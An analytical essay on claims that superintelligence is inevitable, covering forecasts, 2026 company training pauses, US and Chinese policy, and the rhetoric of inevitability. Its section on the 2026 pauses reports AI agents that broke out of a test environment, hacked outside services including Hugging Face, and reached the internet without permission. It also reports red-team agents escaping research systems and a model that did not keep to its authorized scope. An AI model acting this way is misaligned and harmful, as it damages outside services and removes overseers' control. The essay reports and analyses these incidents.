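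The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in early 2025, forecast faster progress than occurred. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the project judged that progress had reached about two-thirds of the pace it had expected. It moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. At two-thirds speed, a step forecast for late 2027, thirty months after publication, would take forty-five months and come in early 2029, which matches the early end of that range.

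Company leaders have made bolder forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's January 2025 prediction that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. It also mentions Musk's forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That date has passed, and few people would say Musk was right, but he named no test that could settle it.

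Forecasts of social effects have a more mixed record. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecasters who did well on benchmarks for 2025 underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. Apparently, people can predict fairly well what machines will be able to do and still misjudge how the public and the market will respond. *AI 2027* did better on one such question. Observer credits it with foreseeing the uneven success of AI agents, which advanced quickly in coding and research while browsers that act on a user's behalf struggled to attract consumers.

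Political forecasts add more uncertainty. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* found that foreign policy experts disagreed about nearly every aspect of AI and its governance in 2035, but agreed that governments were failing to keep up.

These forecasts matter most for a posthuman future because much of Bostrom's list depends on how most people live. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 and 11% to level 10. Vinge had compared the singularity to the rise of human life, or level 10, so by this measure experts think he is probably wrong about the period up to 2040, though an 11% chance is far from negligible.

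### One policy at a time

Almost none of these surveys tests inevitability, which would require asking whether the event would come under every feasible policy. The forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, apply only "if science continues undisrupted". A treaty that stopped the research would be a disruption, so the 2047 date is not evidence about whether such a treaty would work. The AI Futures Project's dates are likewise conditional on progress running as fast as is feasible.

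Suppose a researcher thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 if nobody interferes. She also thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious international halt, which would cut the chance of AGI by then to 10%. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. The 10% is the important number for judging inevitability, but nobody asked her for it, and a newspaper would report the 50%.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 24 kinds of AI risk, both on the current course and with practical safety measures. On the current course, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance. With the measures, five stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and none fell to 5% or below. The experts evidently thought policy would reduce the danger but not remove it. The same method would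 work for the arrival of superintelligence if researchers asked about a range of policies, including an enforced halt.

In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one. These answers don't show whether researchers think anyone could bring about the pace they prefer.

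### Two ways of reading the same history

Fisher and Severini argue that forecasters looking at the same AI systems disagree mainly because they read the history of technology differently. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, are certain of this transformation, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it likely. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, accept long-range forecasting but dispute the projected growth curve. Strong skeptics, including the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu leans the same way and deliberately limited his estimates of AI's economic effects to ten years.

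They trace the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stall. They treat the third as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. If each innovation makes the next one easier, progress keeps accelerating, but if problems multiply faster than solutions, it stalls. The last two centuries fit more than one of these accounts, so no one can tell which is true from knowing how a language model works. Temperament may matter too. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has partly attributed his own fears to being "mildly depressed".

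This explains why Kurzweil and Modis argued for years without either conceding. Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that none of the three questions is open to scientific proof and treat the dispute as largely philosophical. Researchers can measure, over a few years, whether AI systems are speeding up research or running into bottlenecks. The measurements won't show what will happen by 2100, but they should change how much weight a reasonable person gives a forecast for 2030.

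### Can present methods get there?

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), Georgetown computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether it is possible. If it is, he thinks many key innovations are still missing and that enlarging language models won't supply them. He also dismisses AI companies' hope that their models will find the missing ideas by improving themselves, which he considers a recycled version of a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

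Newport's essay gives few reasons for thinking that language models will fall short, but Fisher and Severini report one from Acemoglu. In fields such as management, where it is hard to say what a good result is, a model learns mostly from what people have done in similar situations, so it may copy human performance without surpassing it. Models trained on text written by other models can also get worse, because they repeat their own patterns instead of learning anything new.

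A reader commented under Newport's essay that AI had gone from below 2% to completely solving ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve without training. This is partly right. The best system scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 99.9% with software OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory, but 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models. Even the lower score is a huge gain in six months and makes it hard to argue that present systems can only repeat what they have seen, though it doesn't show that they could run a company or choose a research programme.

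The result also shows that Newport's claim is ambiguous. Besides enlarging language models, companies now train them by trial and error on problems where a computer can check the answer, and give them tools and memory. Size alone may never be enough, but we can't infer much from that about where this combination will lead. Acemoglu's argument has a similar limit. In coding and mathematics, where a program can check the work, a model can learn from its own successes, so human performance need not be a ceiling. His argument is stronger for work that a program can't check, and superintelligence would have to be good at much of that work too.

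The evidence on AI self-improvement is mixed. Observer quotes the head of Anthropic's Claude Code as saying in January 2026 that AI writes "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code merged in May. Either figure is stronger evidence than earlier predictions of self-improving machines had behind them, but writing requested code is easier than knowing which experiments are worth running.

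Many researchers agree with Newport that something is missing. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech describes, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental discovery, 26.2% said present methods might be enough, and 19.4% said they are enough. But 66% said that AGI exists or will come within five years. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 19 of the 103 researchers must think both that AGI needs a fundamental discovery and that this discovery has already happened or will happen within five years. If Popper is right about new knowledge, neither they nor Newport can be sure how far away the discovery is.

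## What AI companies and governments have chosen so far

Forecasts that assume nobody will interfere with AI can't show the effects of interference. Recent history gives some evidence of those effects, because companies chose first to speed the technology up and then, in 2026, to slow parts of it down.

### Was the rise of current AI contingent?

Drago names three decisions that he thinks helped bring general intelligence decades closer. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's language models, although he thinks other uses of it would have been more profitable. OpenAI started as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, although most people in the company did not expect it to succeed. An investment boom followed.

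The donors mattered less than he suggests. He describes a billion-dollar donation. Donors pledged that much in 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $135 million. Much of the money for its large models came from Microsoft, which did expect a return.

Barnett and colleagues see much less room for choice because they estimate, from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, that GPT-4 came only two years after the computing power for it became available. But Google had already published the transformer and OpenAI already existed, so the estimate can't show how long a model like it would have taken without them. Google and Anthropic released comparable models about a year after OpenAI did, which suggests that someone else would have built one fairly soon. Their work was not fully independent of OpenAI's, though, because both had seen that GPT-4 worked and former OpenAI employees had founded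 Anthropic.

Drago's figure of "decades" is also poorly supported. He cites expert forecasts of the time left before AGI, which have shrunk tenfold since 2020. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast time fell only from 37 years to about 17 between 2022 and 2024. Forecasters may also have shortened their estimates because they learned that AGI had always been closer than they thought, not because anyone's decisions brought it closer.

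The release of ChatGPT can't have prompted OpenAI to build GPT-4, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before the release. But the release probably did attract much of the money behind later models.

In all three of Drago's examples, a single organization sped up AI development, but no company can slow everyone down alone. Anthropic had trained its first chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 and kept it from the public, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started the race a few months later. It therefore seems that different choices could have changed when current AI arrived, probably by a few years, but it's doubtful that any single company could have prevented it by holding back.

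### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. But between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced limits on their own work.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
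| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Its agents had hacked outside systems, and its next model looked dangerous |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had reached the internet without permission |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, in which the model learns basic abilities from a large dataset | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment (making a model's goals match what people want) |
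| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | To slow self-improvement |

OpenAI's August pause came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on products continued. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks and restarted it on 28 August. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was meanwhile rewriting the framework that contains its safety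 thresholds.

Before ending the broader September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access. Later that month, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

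In both of OpenAI's training pauses, engineers had a specific problem to fix, and the company ended the pause when it was satisfied with the fix. No company has tried pausing until somebody knows how to control a superintelligence, which could take far longer.

Anthropic's decision to delay model training is better evidence that a company can hold back without an emergency. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, so it risked disappointing new investors.

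Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that Anthropic's rival Google also kept going, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the simplest version of the arms-race argument, a company in that position doesn't stop, but Anthropic partly did. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

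OpenAI also suffered setbacks. It wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports its statement that the September pause hurt it competitively. These companies will evidently accept some commercial loss for a few weeks. It is much less clear whether they would accept it for years, because the damage from falling behind grows as a pause gets longer.

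It is also hard to tell how much the pauses slowed AI down. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year. At that rate, six weeks without any progress would mean 1.6 fewer points. Eleven days would mean about 0.4 fewer, and Epoch's figure for a single model has changed by that much between editions of its table. Epoch's data end on 1 September, before all but the first of the decisions in the table.

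Later data will help only a little, because nobody can observe the same autumn without the pauses. Comparing OpenAI with Google doesn't solve this, since they differ in chips, staff and plans as well as in whether they paused.

### Calls for a slower pace

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to slow it together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so that a slowdown would be possible if people needed one, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

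Their employers soon went further. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower AI progress. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei wants an extra year or two, not a permanent halt. He argues that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

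On 30 November Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, its main elements include mandatory testing, power for regulators to block a training run, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experimental version of this, and Amodei does not present it as a permanent commitment.

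He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed every new generation of models by the full 90 days, and Chinese companies did not wait, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. The real loss would be smaller, because companies could still use their older models for research. But the risk to the lead is why he wants to combine the wait with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

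OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. They want limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, and Business Standard reports that companies would need safeguards before their systems crossed each threshold. Such limits make sense only if companies are going to build superintelligence, and no major developer has publicly given up that goal.

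The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic for racing to superintelligence to set a good example on the way, because this leads others to race too. In June, when Anthropic floated a coordinated slowdown loosely modelled on missile treaties, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". The November delay counts somewhat against Giansiracusa's view, but it doesn't answer Zvi's criticism, because a company that starts training six weeks late is still racing.

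Other critics suspect that the companies want rules that suit them. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulators. Freedom Bunker quotes an entrepreneur, Brivael Le Pogam, who says Amodei has no plan for keeping officials trustworthy. If the companies do stand to gain from regulation, a law would be easier to pass but less likely to keep them from building superintelligence.

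In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity is entering a passage "both turbulent and inevitable". In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. These views are consistent if he thinks powerful AI will arrive whatever people do, but that they can still decide how dangerous it is. The pauses are mainly relevant to the danger, because the companies made them to gain time for safety work.

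### What governments have done

The American government has so far relied on voluntary measures. In June, President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, check their own controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee at each company oversee the results.

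Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord now has some deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027. An auditor could find that a company's controls don't work, but these commitments don't limit how capable a model may become.

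On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Carter reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, and its report on risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel executives to testify. Existing law can therefore put some pressure on developers, but an investigation of past conduct does not limit what they may build.

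Some American politicians want much stricter limits. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he calls "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

He has nevertheless agreed to talk to China about it. In September the two countries announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. He added that they had agreed to alert each other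 to serious incidents, but would go on competing. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this.

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti argues that we can expect China to cooperate because its leaders are as able as anyone to see that building superintelligence would be catastrophic. The talks support his argument only weakly. Two rivals can warn each other about accidents while still competing, without believing that the technology will destroy them both. A warning system and common tests would be useful if the two governments ever negotiated a limit, but neither has proposed one.

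Trump's refusal to slow AI makes a ban less likely in the next few years, but it doesn't show that governments could not stop AI if they tried. Vinge claimed that they would continue even in "deadly fear" of the result, and a president who calls the technology almost completely good is not in deadly fear of it. His refusal is little evidence of how well a ban would work, which is the question that matters for inevitability.

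### How many developers would have to agree

A ban would be easiest to enforce if few developers could break it. Borretti counts two frontier companies, presumably OpenAI and Anthropic, but a ban would have to cover more than those two. Google says its Gemini 4 Neon model ranks first on one index of coding agents, and Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are only a few months apart. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped tomorrow, Google might pass them within months, and Chinese companies might do so within about a year.

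A weaker form of Borretti's argument still holds. As he says, only the United States and China are seriously competing in AI, so their two governments, acting together, could regulate nearly every company now able to advance the frontier. Far more states, several dozen, could have built nuclear weapons.

He also thinks the companies have too little political power to resist regulation. The accord that six of them signed is not binding, which suggests they have more influence than he thinks. But by the end of November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for stricter rules, and the White House was objecting. The government may now be a bigger obstacle to regulation than the companies.

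Frontier AI also depends on people with rare skills. Drago recounts that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, he declined, and the company reportedly persuaded him by adding another $500 million. If so few people can do the work, the 1,386 who signed the July statement could do a lot to slow it by refusing together. But they don't threaten to do so in the statement, and the researcher's change of mind suggests that companies can buy off individuals who refuse.

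Chips are easier to control than people, and the United States already restricts sales of the best ones to China. But the US still licenses some exports, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA. A government that wanted to enforce a ban would have to stop loosening these controls in exchange for other benefits.

The most capable AI may not stay concentrated among a few developers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. If the leading developers halted only after building a dangerous model, an equally capable one might be freely available a few months later, unless the halt also covered open-weight developers.

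Training also keeps getting cheaper. Altman said that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, cost more than $100 million. At the end of 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of a model that was at least as good. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Taken at face value, the two figures mean the cost halved about every seven months.

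Even if the cost of training halved only once a year from now on, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $600,000 in 2040. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres could prevent such a run at first, but by 2040 thousands of organizations could afford it. A ban lasting until then would have to cover smaller and smaller computers, or slow the research that makes training cheaper.

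That extrapolation may be too pessimistic about enforcing a ban, because much of the fall in cost comes from research that a ban could restrict. The four-month gap may also be misleading. Developers of open-weight models learn from the leaders' published methods, and some train their models on stronger models' answers. The gap measures how quickly they can match an existing model, and nobody knows how long they would take to build a better one if the leaders stopped.

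## How claims of inevitability persuade

An inevitability claim is a public statement that a technology will come whatever people do. Governments that believe this are unlikely to try hard to stop the technology. The belief can therefore help bring the technology about even if the belief starts out false, as in the earlier example where expectations led people to put in effort.

In 2019, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the New York Times, "Technology happens because it is possible," according to Obsolete, a newsletter that argues against the inevitability of AGI. He was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. But in a 1945 speech to his colleagues, Oppenheimer had said only that people find the deep things in science because it was possible to find them. He was talking about discoveries, such as learning that uranium atoms split,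 which a physicist can do without building a bomb. Altman's version extends the claim to technology, including the bomb itself.

Scholars who study claims of inevitability mostly read texts closely. This can show how writers make a future seem certain, but we need experiments to find out whether readers believe them, and there are far fewer of those about AI.

### How writers make AI seem certain

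Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from the autumn of 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* has about a thousand words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* has about ten thousand. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which means reading closely for what a text includes, what it leaves out and whose authority its wording supports. He finds that both authors:

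- distance themselves from hype about AI and then make sweeping predictions;
- present AGI as the next stage of history;
- admit risks without letting them change the forecast;
- make their companies seem necessary to the future without discussing them as businesses.

Inevitability comes in with the second of these. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and then describes a path to the Intelligence Age. He sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this leaves out the companies and investors who chose to bet on deep learning. He says that in Altman's telling, humanity arrives at AI the way water arrives at the sea. Barnett and colleagues' essay uses a very similar image of a stream.

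Barkett's own quotations don't fully support him, though. Altman says the path is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people can lack the will. The passage in which Amodei supposedly states the claim directly is about democracy and the rule of law, not the arrival of AGI. Amodei says humanity was heading toward them "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", so he stops short of calling them inevitable. A reader might still finish either essay feeling that AGI is certain, but that would come from how Altman and Amodei tell the story. Barkett didn't study readers, and he acknowledges that his method can't establish whether the essays persuade anyone.

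Barkett also argues that because the chief executives of rival companies wrote such similar essays, the similarity must come at least partly from the position they share. Two essays are not much evidence for this, especially since he picked them partly because they belong to the same genre, and Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. It would help to know whether chief executives of drug or solar companies write about the future in the same way.

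Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three camps that disagree about nearly everything. They chose one text from each:

- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence is likely to wipe out humanity;
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance faster;
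- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is concerned with the harm AI already does, especially to marginalized people.

They asked the same questions of each text, including whether it depicts AI's development as inevitable or as something people can shape. They found determinism in all three. MIRI expects catastrophe, Andreessen expects markets and technology to bring prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequalities.

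But each of these predictions is conditional. MIRI wants governments to create an off switch for AI development, and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. If people can avoid an outcome by adopting a policy, the outcome isn't inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev actually found that all three camps treat the default path as nearly fixed and their own remedy as the only way to avoid it. That may well narrow debate, but the camps aren't telling people that nothing can be done.

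Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who read AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. This is better evidence that the idea has spread beyond companies. Still, Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether policymakers get such ideas from lobbyists, the press or somewhere else.

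*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why visions of AGI have stayed attractive for so long without coming true. The paper is mainly theoretical and draws on statements and documents from leaders in the field. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but what Belsunces Gonçalves calls deep hype promises to transform civilization at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise now and investors have no obvious moment to give up. Vagueness also helps sustain the hype, because a company that promises general intelligence, unlike one that promises a new insulin, can later say it meant something else.

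Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a sociotechnical fiction, meaning an imagined technology that guides research and investment and that people don't recognize as fiction because it has the authority of science behind it. But such a fiction can come true. A crewed Moon landing would have counted as one in 1961, and it happened eight years later. Some of the promises about AGI can also be checked, since several AI leaders have given dates. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 had a date but no test, which supports Belsunces Gonçalves's argument, but anyone can compare last year's predictions about benchmarks with the results.

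The strongest accusation comes from *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a Noema magazine essay by O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork. He describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which executives predict AGI, investors fund it because it seems near, and researchers join the companies where the future is apparently being built. Other kinds of AI research then lose money and talent. He says that if the prediction comes true, it will be because it attracted resources, not because it was accurate to begin with.

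This is a plausible account of how belief could produce its own evidence, but he supports it with examples and doesn't measure how much of the investment depends on such predictions. Some investors may be responding to existing sales instead. One of his examples is that since the middle of the twentieth century, experts have promised human-level AI in a couple of decades, and the date keeps slipping. But in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the expected date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

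### What the claims are useful for

A claim of inevitability can serve as an excuse for the person making it. Barnett and colleagues write that full automation is coming anyway, and that the only decision left is whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or leave it to others. Drago objects that this leaves nobody to blame, and compares it to saying that one was only following orders. The excuse is weak even if the claim is true, just as someone who burgles an unlocked house is guilty even if the house was certain to be burgled.

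Blaming the technology can have a similar effect. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, answer that the break-in was a gross security failure at OpenAI. They argue that saying an agent "went rogue" makes the technology sound impressive and excuses the engineers who left the gap. Altman's remark wasn't an inevitability claim, but it too presents something that particular people could have prevented as an event in history.

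Claims of inevitability also help with recruitment. The essay by Barnett and colleagues ends: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." According to Drago, their company, Mechanize, needs people to believe that automation is inevitable because so few people can do the work. He also notes that earlier in 2025 Barnett had guessed there was a one in three chance that human wages would crash below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. An engineer who took those odds seriously might not want the job, but turning it down achieves nothing if automation will happen anyway.

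People also use this reasoning to justify racing. Obsolete summarizes what people say inside AI companies as "if we don't, someone else will do it", and they assume that someone else would be less responsible. O'Sullivan complains that speed is then treated as safe and caution as reckless. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* similarly complains that talk of a military AI race draws attention away from the possibility of agreeing on limits with adversaries.

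A claim of inevitability can also lead people to dismiss policies before comparing their drawbacks. Barnett and colleagues call the decision between building autonomous agents and building tools for human workers "a false choice". A reader who agrees has no reason to ask what we would lose by favouring the tools. O'Sullivan thinks that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. Some evidently still ask, because in 2026 a member of Congress called for a ban on superintelligence and the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace. Years of inevitability claims didn't prevent either proposal, although we can't tell how many more people would have supported them without those claims.

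Finally, the claims may make people give up. *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) draws on workshops held in 2024 and 2025 with German students aged 15 to 18. The students discussed social media, data protection and stories about AI, and repeatedly said that they felt hopeless about the future and had little power over it. The paper calls this AI resignation and attributes it partly to the students' dependence on digital services and partly to narratives that present AI as inevitable.

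Their examples support the first cause better than the second. One student said he was never bored any more, because he always reached for his phone and watched TikTok. "Like, what else am I supposed to do?" he asked. Others had set screen-time limits and then switched them off. Apps that are hard to put down could make a teenager feel powerless even if nobody had told him that AI was inevitable. The workshops also had no comparison group, and their discussions of AI narratives may have prompted some of the gloom.

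Someone who hears that disaster is coming might also fight it instead of giving up. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts stories about AI by how favourable they are, how capable they assume AI is, and how fast they expect it to advance. She worries that stories of doom could lead people to violence, and mentions a man who attacked Altman's home in early 2026 and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. She doesn't test whether such stories cause violence.

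### When the warning is the inevitable part

People who fear superintelligence make strong claims too, but often about what will happen once it is built. Morris cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think extinction is nearly certain once superintelligence exists. As the "if" in the title suggests, they don't think building it is inevitable, which is why they campaign against it.

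A reader who misses the "if" in a conditional claim will come away with a bleaker message than the writers intended. Morris describes a similar misreading of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. Some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, but headlines implied that credible experts thought extinction might be near.

Some critics of the industry are fatalistic in another way. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that some scholars consider AI's harms so deeply embedded in society that reform is futile. That belief could discourage regulation as much as a company's claim that regulation cannot stop progress, even though the scholars and the company have opposite aims.

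### Hastening the inevitable

Drago says that people contradict themselves when they urge others to bring about something they call inevitable. Karl Marx held that revolution was a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. John Calvin taught that God had already decided who would be saved, yet he preached constantly. "He behaved like he was wrong," Drago writes. By the same reasoning, Barnett and colleagues wouldn't need to hire anyone if they believed their own thesis.

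The puzzle is older than Marx or Calvin. Ancient philosophers discussed the "lazy argument": if fate has decided that you will recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that fate may have decided both that you will recover and that you will call the doctor. Calvin could say something similar, since he believed that God uses preaching to bring the chosen to faith.

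Barnett and colleagues can't use this reply, because they say that the same technologies will arrive "regardless of what choices we make now". They must therefore hold that automation will come even if nobody answers their job advertisement. If it came only because engineers kept taking such jobs, engineers could prevent it by refusing them.

They have a better reply, which Marx also gave. In the preface to *Capital* he wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Someone who considers an event both inevitable and good can consistently work to hasten it, because its date may still be open and can matter a great deal. About 60 million people die each year. If full automation led to medicine that prevented a tenth of those deaths, bringing it forward by a year would save about six million people. Barnett and colleagues argue along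 these lines, because they expect automation to produce cures that greatly extend life.

The same reasoning can favour delay. Suppose automation is inevitable and has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but delaying it by a year for more safety research would reduce that chance to 9%. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save 80 million lives on average and lose six million. These figures are invented, but they show that whether to hasten automation depends on its risks, which could be large or small even if automation is inevitable.

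Who controls the technology can also matter. Suppose two companies are equally able to build a superintelligence and one or the other certainly will. The first would run a 5% risk of disaster and the second a 15% risk. It makes sense for an engineer to join the first company even though a superintelligence will be built either way. But the engineer would need some reason to think that the first company is safer and that helping it won't make its rival hurry and take more risks.

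So Drago's charge of incoherence fails against anyone who cares about timing or control. But the reply weakens the excuse he finds most objectionable. If it matters when automation comes, then people who bring it forward by a year are responsible for what happens in that year, including the wages lost and the safety research left unfinished for lack of time. Barnett and colleagues therefore can't comfortably claim both that their work makes a difference and that they bear no responsibility for the result.

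### Interested speakers

Discover Magazine advises readers to notice who is calling AI inevitable and why, because companies make money when people adopt it. O'Sullivan goes further and describes executives' predictions as politics disguised as forecasts. Asking about motives is sensible, but a claim can be true even if the person making it benefits when others believe it.

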